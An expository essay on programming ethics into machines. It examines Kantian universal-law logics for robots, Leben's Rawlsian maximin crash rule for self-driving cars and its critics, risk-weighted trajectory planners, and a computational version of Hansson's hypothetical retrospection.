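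The last step is to look for a contradiction. City engineers would soon notice that most emergency signals were false and would disconnect the receivers, so the code would no longer get anyone through a red light. The robot's plan depends on the code working, so the maxim fails and the robot has to wait. The maxim would fail even if the lights kept responding to every signal, because the vehicles on all four sides of a crossing can't all go first.

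People often confuse this test with the Golden Rule. Olson (2026) points out in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* that Kant wasn't asking whether you would want others to act as you do. Even if a delivery company didn't mind other vehicles faking emergencies, its maxim would still fail, because the company can't consistently rely on a signal that everyone fakes.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as a contradiction. On one view, a maxim fails if the act would become impossible once everyone adopted the maxim. False promises fail this test because nobody would believe promises any more. The test works for acts that depend on a convention, but not for violence, since a robot could still ram cyclists to clear its path even if everyone else did the same. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard therefore defends a "practical" interpretation, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve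 its purpose. If everyone rammed others to arrive sooner, the robot would be rammed too, and ramming would no longer help it arrive sooner.

According to the philosopher Elijah Millgram, Kant's recent followers set the test out as a series of steps and call it the "CI-procedure", after Kant's term "categorical imperative". The first step, identifying the maxim, is the hardest to program.

### Powers's three readings

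*Deontological Machine Ethics* (Powers, 2005) suggests that a machine could classify actions as forbidden, permissible or obligatory by checking maxims for consistency. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2011; first published 2006) considers three views of how Kant's test works, each needing a different kind of logic.

Powers calls the simplest view "mere consistency". The machine deduces actions directly from facts and rejects any maxim that produces a contradiction. But this may rule out almost nothing. The machine would reject "I will signal an emergency and not signal an emergency", but it wouldn't reject "I will signal a false emergency to get priority" unless someone added information about how people respond to false signals. Powers proposed supplying such information through subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules.

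In the view Powers calls commonsense practical reasoning, the machine has to work with generalisations that have exceptions. For example, people go on trusting emergency signals after the occasional false one. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, so Powers turned to nonmonotonic logic, in which it can. A machine might assume that a signal is genuine until it learns otherwise, but it first has to check that the assumption doesn't contradict anything else it has stored. No general method can always complete that check in a logic that can express "everyone" and "someone".

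The third view, "coherency", treats moral deliberation as similar to belief revision, the logic of deciding what to give up when a new belief conflicts with old ones. Suppose a robot holds the maxims "arrive on time" and "don't deceive other road users", and finds that today it can't act on both. Dropping either one restores consistency, so the robot also needs a ranking of its maxims, which consistency alone can't supply. A new robot has no earlier maxims, so any maxim it considers first will count as coherent.

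Powers described what a Kantian machine would need but didn't build one. Eleven years after Powers's essay, Bentzen and Lindner observed in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2017) that formalizing the universal law was still effectively an open problem.

### A logic for the universal law

Taylor Olson, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, has since proposed the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, or FULL. Olson gives three reasons for preferring Kant's test to a list of moral axioms such as "do not harm".

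Such axioms usually cover actions but not purposes, so they don't separate a company that cuts pollution out of duty from one that does it for publicity. People also have to write down their moral intuitions in advance. For example, an axiom against harm, like Asimov's first law, needs an exception for surgeons. Finally, a machine that takes its axioms as given can't join in an argument about whether they are right. This objection also applies to FULL, since a machine using it would have to take the universal law as given.

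FULL is a modal logic, meaning it has operators that apply to whole statements, such as "it is permissible that". *Causes* links an act, or the omission of one, to its result. *Wills* links an agent to what it is committed to bringing about. *For* joins an act to its purpose and so expresses a maxim. By definition, a rational agent never wills both something and its opposite, and it wills whatever follows from what it wills. When it acts for a purpose, it must take the act to be a cause of that purpose.

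In Olson's main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers promising falsely to repay her friend Jan. Her maxim is

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli)).

To turn this into a universal law, FULL replaces the names with variables. The agent, and anyone or anything named in the purpose, becomes "every". Anyone else named in the act becomes "some". The result is

for every *x*: Wills(*x*, HasTravelMoney(*x*)) → for some *y*: Does(*x*, falsePromise(*y*)),

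or in English, "everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone". Karli's maxim is permissible if and only if she can will this law and her own maxim together, given the background facts, without a contradiction.

Olson works through three cases on paper. Each needs some background facts, and in each the maxim turns out to be impermissible.

| Maxim | Background facts | What Karli ends up willing |
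|---|---|---|
| Make a false promise to get travel money | Someone else wants travel money; a promise brings money only if the other person believes it; nobody believes promises if anyone makes false ones | That her promise will bring her money, and that it won't |
| Murder a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely | Someone else wants to be hired over Karli; murder secures a job only if nobody murders the murderer | That the murder will secure the job, and that it won't |
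| Never help anyone, to have time for leisure | Everyone wants leisure; nobody can stay alive without some help | That she is alive, and that she isn't |

The case about helping needs the extra rule that an agent must be alive to will anything. Kantians call the resulting duty imperfect because it requires Karli to help somebody at some time but doesn't say whom or when. Olson derives this duty formally, but the formula, read literally, oddly obliges Karli to help someone *for the purpose of having leisure*.

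Olson also discusses the surgeon, though without a formal proof. If every surgeon cut into willing patients to save their lives, cutting would still save lives, so the maxim passes the test and nobody has to write an exception for surgeons.

The false promise is the standard textbook example, but Olson's version has a flaw. It assumes as a background fact that a single false promise, made by anyone, stops everyone from believing any promise. Karli's own lie would be enough to do that, so her maxim contradicts itself even if nobody else acts on it, and the contradiction doesn't depend on the universal law. Olson acknowledges that real promising survives occasional lies, and hopes to add expressions such as "few" and "most" to the logic. Much the same difficulty led Powers to nonmonotonic logic. The other two cases don't have this flaw, because one murder by Karli doesn't put her own life in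 danger, and other people may help her even if she never helps them.

### Treating people as ends

Kant stated his supreme moral law in several ways. The best known after the universal law is that you should treat humanity, in yourself or anyone else, never merely as a means but always also as an end. Bentzen and Lindner programmed their interpretation of this version in HERA (the Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent), a Python library.

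A person first enters a model of the situation: the possible actions, their consequences, what causes what, the goal of each action, and whom each action or consequence helps or harms. An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals benefits her and none of its goals harms her. Bentzen and Lindner offer two definitions of treating someone as a means. Under the narrower one, an action treats someone as a means if it, or one of its effects, affects her in the course of bringing about the goal. The wider one includes anyone affected by any direct consequence, even a side effect. An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

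In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers so that Celia will be happy when she sees how pleased Alice is. Everyone is better off, but the action is impermissible because Bob uses Alice's happiness to please Celia without having it as a goal. If he also wants Alice to be happy, he may give her the flowers. Bentzen and Lindner present this as an advantage over utilitarianism, which would permit the gift in either case.

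The delivery robot's false emergency fails here too, since the drivers who stop for it gain nothing. Unfortunately, a real emergency fails for the same reason. An ambulance reaches the hospital sooner because other drivers stop, but they don't benefit from the patient's survival. If the model includes their delay, the ambulance is not permitted to use its siren unless its crew also has some goal that benefits the drivers. Bentzen and Lindner accept this kind of consequence, and say that a taxi passenger must have the driver's earning money among her goals. Kant's universal law permits the ambulance to use its siren, because people would go on trusting the emergency code if every vehicle with a dying patient used it and no other vehicle did. Kant regarded his formulas as versions of one law, but the versions programmers have written can give different answers.

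HERA has run on a physical robot, but apparently not with this formula. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, describes IMMANUEL, a robot that judges moral dilemmas and explains its verdicts aloud. It used utilitarianism, a rule against doing harm and two other principles, none of them Kant's. Bentzen and Lindner demonstrated the Kantian formula in a short Python session about a man considering suicide, and named self-driving cars and care robots as future aims.

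The formula about ends isn't procedural by the definition used so far. It specifies in advance that anyone an action uses must benefit from its goal, and the program only checks whether a particular action meets this requirement. Bentzen and Lindner call the formula an ethical principle. They found that it permits a man to let someone drown, because he doesn't use her for anything. So they added a "meritorious principle", which requires the agent to choose, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. This moves the system still further from a procedure.

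### Is the test empty?

The oldest objection to the universal law test is that it has no content. Hegel complained that it can condemn theft only if we already assume there should be property. Powers had a similar worry about programs that check only for consistency.

The best evidence on this comes from a program in *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022). Singh used about 100 lines of code to add the universal law to an existing logic of obligation in Isabelle, software that finds and checks proofs. If the law had already followed from that logic, adding it would have changed nothing, so Singh first checked that it didn't.

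Singh then compared lies with jokes. Both are knowingly false statements, but only a lie must be believed to serve its purpose. Singh added one fact about trust, that if everyone makes the same false statement, no one will believe it. Isabelle then proved that lying is prohibited and joking permissible, without having been given a rule about either.

This seems a good answer to the charge of emptiness. The prohibition on lying follows from the universal law and the fact about trust together, but from neither alone. The fact about trust is empirical rather than moral, since a psychologist could test it without taking a view on whether lying is wrong. Singh also reports that the program passed all eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, compared with two for an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy. That is weaker evidence, because Singh chose the tests and used them to develop the program.

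But because the verdicts depend on facts, a missing fact can change them. Singh also considers a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. The program classifies lying to him as permissible, on the assumption that he is concealing his intentions. Singh notes that the assumptions about belief weren't strong enough to produce a prohibition, and the proof doesn't use them. "Permissible" here means only that nothing in the program's information rules the act out. Likewise, a delivery robot with no information about how cities respond to false alarms would classify sending one as permissible. A list of principles has gaps too, but people can probably spot a missing rule more easily than a missing fact about traffic engineering.

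Some of the background facts also fit humans much better than robots. Karli has to help others because she couldn't stay alive without help. A robot isn't alive, though one might say that it needs people to charge and repair it. That argument would weaken as robots became more self-sufficient, and a robot that could maintain itself would have no duty to help anybody. Most people who want a helpful robot would rather write "help people" into its instructions.

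### Maxims written to pass

The more serious problem is that one action fits many maxims. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." If everyone acted on this, only people called John Doe would lie, and trust would survive. A delivery robot could similarly test the maxim "When I am unit 4471 and it is three o'clock on a Tuesday, I will signal a false emergency to get priority." One false alarm a week wouldn't ruin the system, so the maxim would pass.

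Singh's program does exclude bad maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the purpose, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast." Singh found that the universal law becomes inconsistent if it applies to these. The John Doe maxim isn't of this kind, and Singh accepts that the program cannot tell which circumstances are morally relevant.

Olson avoids the problem by leaving circumstances out of maxims. Because FULL also replaces names with variables, the robot can't make an exception for unit 4471. The drawback is that circumstances often matter. Going through a red light to arrive sooner is usually wrong, but not when a police officer is waving the traffic through.

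It also does not stop anyone from describing the act in a convenient way. Olson's example is that murdering Jan is also "destroying a collection of cells", and under that description it might pass. The robot could describe its false alarm as "broadcasting a short radio message", which all late vehicles could do without any harm.

A poor description can also make a harmless action fail the test. Suppose the robot's maxim is "I will take the back lane in order to avoid the traffic." If everyone avoiding traffic took the back lane, it would fill up and the maxim would defeat its own purpose. On the practical interpretation the maxim is impermissible, though there is nothing wrong with taking the back lane. "I will take whichever route is emptiest" passes, because traffic would spread out if everyone did that. A person can easily see that the second maxim describes the robot's action more fairly,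 but the test provides no way to choose between the two descriptions.

Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, suggests that language models could help because they are good at picking out what is relevant in context. Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini to act as a Kantian and judge Harry, who had baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini's first maxim was about using such an oven "even though it wastes energy and resources", and it failed the test. When asked for other maxims, Gemini gave one about not being able to afford a better oven, which "might pass or fail" depending on how it was framed. Another was about using the oven "this one time" while working towards a more sustainable solution, which was more likely to pass.

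Sanwoolu sees some sensitivity to moral context in these answers but concedes that Gemini reasoned mostly about environmental consequences rather than contradictions. The answers also illustrate the objection, because the verdict changed with the wording even though Harry baked the same bread each time. The phrase "this one time" is a more responsible-sounding version of the John Doe trick.

A Kantian answer comes from Barbara Herman, whose work Sanwoolu discusses. She argues that people learn "rules of moral salience" as they grow up. People use these rules to pick out the features of a situation that need moral attention, but not to decide what to do about them. In Herstein and Malcai's terms, they look like procedural norms, since they concern how to deliberate. A designer could give a delivery robot the rule that if an action would make someone believe something false, the maxim must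 include that fact. The robot then couldn't describe its false alarm as just a short radio message.

Principles return at this point. The rule doesn't forbid deception, and it would still allow jokes. But the designer chose deception, rather than the message's length or the day of the week, because deception matters morally. Olson similarly concludes that FULL reduces the moral intuition people have to build into a machine but may not remove the need for it.

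### Does the machine have to be a Kantian?

Some philosophers think this project rests on a mistake. Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, argue that a machine can't be a moral agent in Kant's sense, because such an agent chooses the moral law over its inclinations, and a machine has neither inclinations nor a will. They conclude that moral responsibility for what a machine does always lies with the people who design and program it.

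Sanwoolu agrees that machines aren't Kantian agents but says they don't need to be. A child may tell the truth only because a parent has forbidden lying, and so act as the principle requires without yet grasping why lying is wrong. Similarly, the universal law can constrain what a machine does without making it accountable. Powers was content with an imitation of moral deliberation, and remarked in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* that perhaps "a great many humans do no better".

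That reply is convincing about agency. A delivery robot that never fakes an emergency is useful whether or not it respects the moral law. But the test still needs a maxim, and for Kant a maxim is the principle on which the agent really acts. If a robot uses a conventional planner, engineers can read the goal and the chosen action from its memory and use them to write the maxim. A robot driven by a trained neural network may contain no such record. A language model could write a plausible maxim for it, but the maxim might have little to do with why the robot sent the signal.

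## A Rawlsian crash rule for self-driving cars

Applying Kant's test to a machine's action requires knowing why the machine is acting. Rawls's original position suggests a test that requires only an estimate of how each available action would affect each person.

The philosopher Derek Leben turned this idea into a crash rule in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The rule is for emergencies in which a car will endanger someone whatever it does, such as when pedestrians step out from behind a parked van and the car can miss them only by hitting a wall. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each action it could take, then takes the action that a self-interested person would accept without knowing which of those people they would be.

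Engineers have told Leben that good cars will avoid situations where they must choose between victims. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, answers that American drivers have about 30,000 fatal crashes a year, so cars ten times as safe would still have about 3,000. Only some of those would involve such a choice. But a car also has to rank possible collisions constantly to steer away from the worse ones, and a car that ranked them all equally would treat hitting a person as no worse than hitting a traffic cone.

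### How the rule works

Someone who might end up in any position has a reason to make the worst position as good as possible. This reasoning leads to the maximin rule, which a short program can carry out. The car finds the lowest survival chance anyone would have under each action, then takes the action for which that chance is highest.

Suppose the car can take action A or action B, and two people, Ana and Ben, are in danger. Adding up their chances of survival under each action gives the expected number of survivors for that action.

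| Action | Ana | Ben | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Maximin picks B, because its worst-off person has a 40% chance of survival rather than 30%. A car that maximised expected survivors would pick A.

Small differences in the chance of survival can decide what the car does. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post about Leben's paper, works through a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes in a straight line, each pedestrian has a 5% chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance. Everyone else has a 99% chance in each case. The lowest chance of survival is higher if the car brakes, so it brakes and hits the pedestrians, although about 1.2 people would survive on average, compared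 with about 4 if it swerved. If the 5% and the 1% were swapped, the car would swerve.

When the lowest chances of survival are equal, the car sets them aside and compares the next-lowest. Leben has changed his mind about how to do this. Suppose the first action leaves one person with a 1% chance of survival and five people with 99%, and the second does the reverse. The 2017 rule set aside every tied figure at once, which leaves only the 99% figures, so the car chooses at random. The rule in the book, leximin, sets aside one tied figure per action at a time. After one 1% figure is removed from each action, the second still has four people at 1%, so the car takes the first, which gives the five people a 99% chance.

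He switched to leximin because the old rule could miss an improvement. Suppose three people's chances of survival are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 under one action and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 under another. The first action is better for one person and worse for nobody. But the old rule removed every 0.1, which left only 0.2s on both sides, so it chose at random. Leximin chooses at random only when the two sets of figures match one to one.

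### Harsanyi's challenge

In the 2017 paper, Leben took over Rawls's assumption that self-interested people in the original position would use maximin. The economist John Harsanyi had argued decades earlier that they wouldn't. If you have an equal chance of being any of *N* people, your expected utility is

EU = (U₁ + U₂ + … + U*ₙ*) / *N*,

which is simply the average utility of the group. A selfish person behind the veil should therefore choose whatever makes the average highest, and this is a form of utilitarianism. In the case of Ana and Ben, such a person has a 60% chance of survival under action A and 45% under B. It's hard to see why anyone who wanted to live would choose B.

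Leben concedes in his book that a self-interested person should maximise expected value, but he denies that anyone in the original position could calculate it, because the veil also hides how many people are in each place. He calls this a "thick" veil. Behind it, you know that action A leaves somebody with a 30% chance and somebody else with a 90% chance, but the 30% might apply to one person or to a million. He argues that you should play safe because you can't work out the odds.

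This argument isn't fully convincing. Being unable to calculate an expected value doesn't show that maximin is the right substitute. The car can also detect how many people are in front of it, so a defender of the thick veil has to explain why the car should ignore that information.

Leben gives two reasons for the thick veil. The first is that people who know the proportions can discount a minority. If you know that one person in fifty is paralysed, you can gamble on not being that person, but if you don't know the proportion, you have to take the interests of paralysed people as seriously as your own. The second is that the thick veil leads to a better rule. He thinks the purpose of morality is to get self-interested creatures to cooperate, and he tests moral theories on games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners who each do what is best for themselves both get longer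 sentences than if they had both stayed silent. He finds that maximin produces cooperation in every game he describes, while utilitarianism fails to do so in one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the second argument, he chooses the veil because of the rule it produces. He says so openly, but it means that the bargain no longer settles the choice between maximin and average utility. Both sides imagine selfish people who don't know their own place, but they get different rules because they hide different facts from those people.

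Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the disagreement to the continuity axiom, a seemingly harmless assumption about rational choice. Under this axiom, if you prefer one outcome to a second and the second to a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to you as the middle one. For example, if you prefer being unhurt to having a broken arm, and a broken arm to death, then some small risk of death is no worse than a certain broken arm. A person who judges each option by its worst possible outcome would not accept this trade-off, and would take the broken arm however small the risk of death.

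### One percentage point

A crash with ten people shows how much maximin can cost.

| Action | One person | Each of nine others | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.99 | 9.21 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.32 | 3.19 |

Maximin picks B. One person's chance of survival rises by one percentage point, each of the others loses 67 points, and on average about six more people die. Maximin would still pick B if there were nine million others. If the first person's chance under B were 0.30 instead of 0.31, the lowest chances under A and B would be tied, and leximin would pick A based on the next lowest. No car is likely to estimate survival to within one percentage point, so under this rule an estimation error could decide whether nine people live.

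The philosopher Geoff Keeling defends the relevance of trolley problems to real cars in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019). But he argues in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Keeling, 2017) that we have reason to reject Leben's answer to them.

His argument uses the Archimedean property, a close relative of the continuity axiom. Under this property, if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should also prefer a gamble between A and C to a certain B, provided the chance of C is small enough. Suppose A is a 99% chance of survival, B a 31% chance and C a 30% chance. A gamble that gives C one time in a million and A otherwise is surely better than a certain B. Maximin ranks B higher because it compares only the worst outcomes, 30% and 31%.

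Keeling also doubts that Leben's parties are bargaining over what Rawls's parties divide, which is "primary goods" that everyone needs whatever else they want. Survival is a primary good, but a *probability* of survival may not be one, so Leben's parties are choosing between gambles. He adds that if the car had complete information, leximin would save the larger group in a choice between one person and many, so the random choice in Leben's paper depends on the car's lack of information.

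Leben's later book bears on all three points. It accepts leximin, so the number of people harmed now counts when the possible losses are equal. It treats the chance of survival as a stand-in for health in general, and so as a measure of a primary good rather than a good in its own right, though the parties are still gambling. Leben would presumably answer the Archimedean argument with the thick veil, since nobody behind it could know that the chance of being the unlucky person was one in a million. The strength of that answer depends on the reasons for hiding the probability.

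Philosophical Disquisitions reports his other defence, that any moral rule will give some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone choose between maximin and a rule that would have saved six more people. His argument from cooperation doesn't help either. He justified preferring leximin by asking whether one action is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and neither action in the crash with ten people passes that test. A crash also isn't a cooperation game, since the people in it have nothing to gain from working together.

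### Crash rules from other bargains

Other contractarians, who derive moral rules from what self-interested people would agree to, have sided with Harsanyi in the case of cars. In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) examine a proposal by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, which starts from the assumption that every owner can choose between a car that protects its passengers at all costs and one that minimises harm to everybody.

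Each owner does better with a selfish car, whatever the others choose, because they benefit from other owners' restraint if those owners are considerate and avoid being at a disadvantage if they are selfish. So everyone buys a selfish car, and all are less safe than if everyone had bought a considerate one. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the same setting should be compulsory for all. To choose it, they ask what a selfish person would want without knowing their position in a future accident. Assuming that every position is equally likely, they conclude that this person would want the setting that minimises harm.

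They don't need a veil to create this ignorance, because real people don't know which accident they will have. That makes their bargain more realistic than Leben's, but it also makes the ignorance less complete, since someone who never rides in a car knows they will never be the passenger.

Hübner and White object that the same reasoning would justify the "survival lottery", a scheme imagined by the philosopher John Harris. Whenever two patients need different organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person and transplant the organs. The lottery raises everyone's chance of a long life, so selfish people who didn't know their own future should agree to it, even though most people find it monstrous.

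Hübner and White argue that the bargain ignores the difference between people who are already involved in a crash and people who aren't. Suppose a car's brakes fail as it approaches five people in the road, and it could turn into a café terrace where one person is drinking coffee. The five have a claim to be helped, but the person on the terrace has a claim to be left alone, which may be stronger. A harm-minimising car would turn towards the terrace. So would a car running Leben's revised rule if everyone's danger was equal, while one running his 2017 rule would toss a coin.

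A contractarian could reply that people behind the veil might choose to protect bystanders, because everyone wants there to be places where no car will deliberately hit them. That seems plausible to me only if the parties can value things besides their chance of survival, and both Leben and the harm minimisers leave such things out of the calculation.

### Helmets, age and occupation

Every crash rule needs numbers, and choosing what to count is a moral decision. Leben proposes a harm score for each person, based on the speed and angle of the impact and on whether the person is walking, cycling or inside a vehicle. The score also includes age and body size, if the car can detect them, because they affect the chance of survival. He excludes religion, race and occupation, so he objects to public surveys that ask whether a car should spare an executive or a homeless person.

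If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one has a helmet, maximin directs it to hit the rider with the helmet, because records of what protects people show that this rider is more likely to survive. Jesse Kirkpatrick complained in *Slate* that this penalises responsible riders and might encourage them to ride without helmets.

Leben has a good answer to the worry about incentives. A rider is far more likely to be in an ordinary accident than in one where a car chooses between victims, so going without a helmet to avoid being chosen would be like refusing to wear a seat belt because belts occasionally trap people. His answer about fairness is weaker. He says the program is designed only to raise the lowest chance of survival, not to punish or target anyone. But the rider's complaint is that buying a helmet made them the one the car hits, and it is just as strong whatever the programmer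 intended.

He also says that if leximin is the best rule from the original position, its result is fair by definition. But Rawls holds that even fair bets justify a result only if people actually made them, and the motorcyclist never agreed to such a bet.

### Does the car run a procedure?

The car in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* finds the worst-off person's chance of survival under each action, then picks the action for which that chance is highest. The abstract describes the car as calculating what a self-interested person would agree to, but the program doesn't simulate a veil of ignorance or any bargaining. Leben worked through the bargain once, while designing the rule, and the car only applies the conclusion. By Herstein and Malcai's definition, the rule is a substantive norm because it directly favours one result. The car is as principle-based as Winfield's robot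 beside the hole, though its principle has a more elaborate justification.

The random choice between matching sets of figures is an exception because it is a lottery between equal claims. Leben also wants robots to ask people about their preferences and revise the numbers to match, so that a shop robot would sell cigarettes to an adult who understands the risk. Asking would be a procedural step at run time, but he accepts that a car about to crash has no time for it.

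Even at design time, the bargain has less authority for Leben than for Rawls. Rawls presented it as pure procedural justice, in which an outcome is just because a fair procedure produced it, as in a lottery. Leben calls the original position a tool. He believes that some solutions to the problem of cooperation are objectively better than others, as some bridges are, and he judges the tool by whether it finds them. In Rawls's terms, this makes the bargain more like a trial, which can be fair and still reach the wrong verdict. If a different procedure produced more cooperation, Leben would have to switch to it.

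Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, use a different part of Rawls's work, his idea of public reason. They start from the fact that reasonable people continue to disagree about morality, including how cars should act in crashes and distribute risk in ordinary traffic. They therefore propose justifying the rules by reasons that people with different moral views can accept. The citizens who have to live with the rules carry out this procedure, which could lead to maximin, harm minimisation or another rule for the car.

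### What engineers did with maximin

Leben suggested how a car might use his rule in ordinary driving. The program would treat the road as a landscape in which the destination is a valley and each obstacle is a hill, and the car would roll downhill between the hills. The worse a collision with an obstacle would be for its worst-off victim, the higher the hill would be. He proposed, but didn't run, a simulation of millions of encounters to compare this program with a utilitarian version. He predicted that the utilitarian cars would have fewer collisions in total, while his might have fewer fatal ones.

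Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built something more complete, and maximin is only one part of it. Their planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and estimates the risk to each road user on every path. Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. If possible, the planner rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk, so it might stay behind a cyclist rather than overtake. It gives each remaining path a cost for risk, comfort and progress, and follows the cheapest one. The cost for risk is

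J = *w*_B J_B + *w*_E J_E + *w*_M J_M − *w*_B J_R.

J_B is the average risk to all road users, and J_E is the average difference in risk between them. J_M is the maximin term, based on the greatest harm anyone could suffer. J_R discounts the risk to people who caused the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule, though never to zero. The *w*s are weights.

The maximin term differs from Leben's rule because it ignores how likely a collision is, while the survival chances in his rule take that likelihood into account. Suppose one path has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision that would almost certainly kill a cyclist, and another has a one-in-ten chance of a collision that would have a 50% chance of killing her. Leben's rule selects the first path, but the maximin term alone favours the second.

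Geisslinger and colleagues deal with this by raising the greatest harm to a power of one or more, which makes it smaller. A collision with a harm of 0.8 and a probability of 1% adds a risk of only 0.008, but without the power its maximin cost would be 0.8. A power of 10 would reduce that to about 0.11. So equal weights don't necessarily give the principles equal influence, and somebody has to choose the power as well as the weights.

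The team tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner put its own car at about the same risk as the selfish one did, while people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less risk. The simulated accidents mostly confirmed this, but in places the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to people outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this similarity to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

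These results support planning for other people's safety, but the team tested the principles together, so nobody can tell how much the maximin term contributed. The team also left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users didn't react to the car.

Geisslinger and colleagues don't claim to know the right weights. They want a social consensus to set them and planned to ask road users, so they again rely on a procedure, this time to choose between principles. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, later proposed another decision model for self-driving cars that also combines several principles.

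In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) question whose estimate of risk should count, pointing out that the 2022 planner assesses risk only from the car's point of view. When a car passes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, the move may be fully planned, but the other driver doesn't know the plan. They also mention a published criticism that the planner takes some of its ethical principles out of context and that these principles can conflict.

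Tolksdorf and colleagues' own planner can minimise the car's risk, the risk as other road users would see it, or both together. At one simulated junction, the car turned left ahead of the traffic when the planner minimised only the car's risk, and waited when it minimised both. Across 683 scenarios, minimising both raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with minimising the car's risk alone, and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising risk only from the others' perspective put the car in much more danger without consistently making anyone else much safer. As in the 2022 tests, the other vehicles didn't react to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues also had to set by hand how uncertain the other road users were about what the car would do.

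They describe the best setting as balancing everyone's risk, but the formula is much closer to Harsanyi's approach than to Rawls's. It adds the car's risk to the risks of all the others and counts each equally, so a large enough benefit to many people can outweigh a loss to the person in most danger.

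## Judging a choice by how it would look afterwards

A self-driving car that multiplies each possible harm by its probability is calculating an expected value, the average result it would get if it faced the same situation many times. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks averages leave out much of what matters morally about risk, and has proposed a procedure called hypothetical retrospection. Before choosing, you consider how each option could turn out. You then imagine looking back from the end of each of these futures and ask whether your choice was defensible, given what you knew when you made it.

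Moral philosophers long neglected the ethics of risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes a conventional division of labour, in which moral philosophers judge acts whose results are certain and decision theorists work out what is rational when results are uncertain. Neither group has to ask whether it is wrong to expose someone to a risk. Risk analysts normally treat a one-in-a-thousand chance that 1,000 people will die as equivalent to one certain death, and their calculations give the same result whether or not the people in danger are the ones who benefit.

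Hansson points out that few people defend such a calculation after an accident. A company whose factory has exploded rarely says that the deaths were an acceptable part of a policy that does more good than harm. It admits that it should have done more, or blames someone else.

### Given what you knew then

The everyday form of the argument, "don't do that, you'll regret it", relies on regret, which is a poor guide because people also regret decisions that were right. Someone who refuses to put her savings into a risky company may regret it when the shares soar and still think that refusing was sensible. Hansson therefore keeps the chooser's information and moral values fixed as they were at the moment of decision.

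Someone looking back on a choice can also appeal to what might have happened but didn't. Suppose a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building, and there is never a fire. The owner can still defend the expense because there might have been a fire. If there is a fire, the owner may wish the building had sprinklers too, but can reply that a fire was unlikely and that sprinklers would have used up the money for other investments.

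Nobody can imagine every future, so Hansson suggests looking for the ones in which each option would be hardest to defend. These futures should also end on the same date. Someone choosing between 10,000 euros next month and a lottery ticket that may pay 30,000 in a year should look back on both options from a year ahead, when they would know whether the ticket had won.

Hansson recommends choosing an option that is defensible in every future, if there is one. Often there isn't, and he then recommends the option that is most defensible in the future where it is hardest to defend. This resembles maximin, except that it compares how defensible the choices are rather than how well people fare.

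The procedure doesn't specify what makes a choice defensible, so someone could use it even if they rejected Hansson's view that everyone has a prima facie right not to be put at risk by others. In his view, other people may override that right if the risk is part of a social system that benefits the person exposed to it, as when she accepts the danger from other people's cars and may drive one herself.

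### The coin and the apple

Hansson didn't give exact steps for comparing futures, so *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* supplies some that a computer can follow. Simon Kolker wrote it at the University of Manchester with three colleagues, including Louise Dennis, who had worked on model checking the consequence engine.

The program receives a list of possible actions and, for each action, the branches that could follow, with their probabilities. It starts by assuming that every branch is acceptable. Branches of different actions can then attack each other. If the principle is a rule, branch *x* attacks branch *y* only if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

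1. Did *y* break the rule when *x* didn't?
2. Was *y*'s action more likely to break the rule than *x*'s action?

The first question is a complaint made with hindsight, and the second brings back what the chooser knew. For utilitarianism, *x* must have brought more utility than *y*, and *x*'s action must have had at least as much expected utility. The program then scores each action *a*:

acceptability(*a*) = 1 − the total probability of the branches of *a* that another branch attacks.

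The machine picks the action with the highest score. The idea of arguments that attack one another comes from formal argumentation, but here one machine produces all the arguments by comparing its own possible futures.

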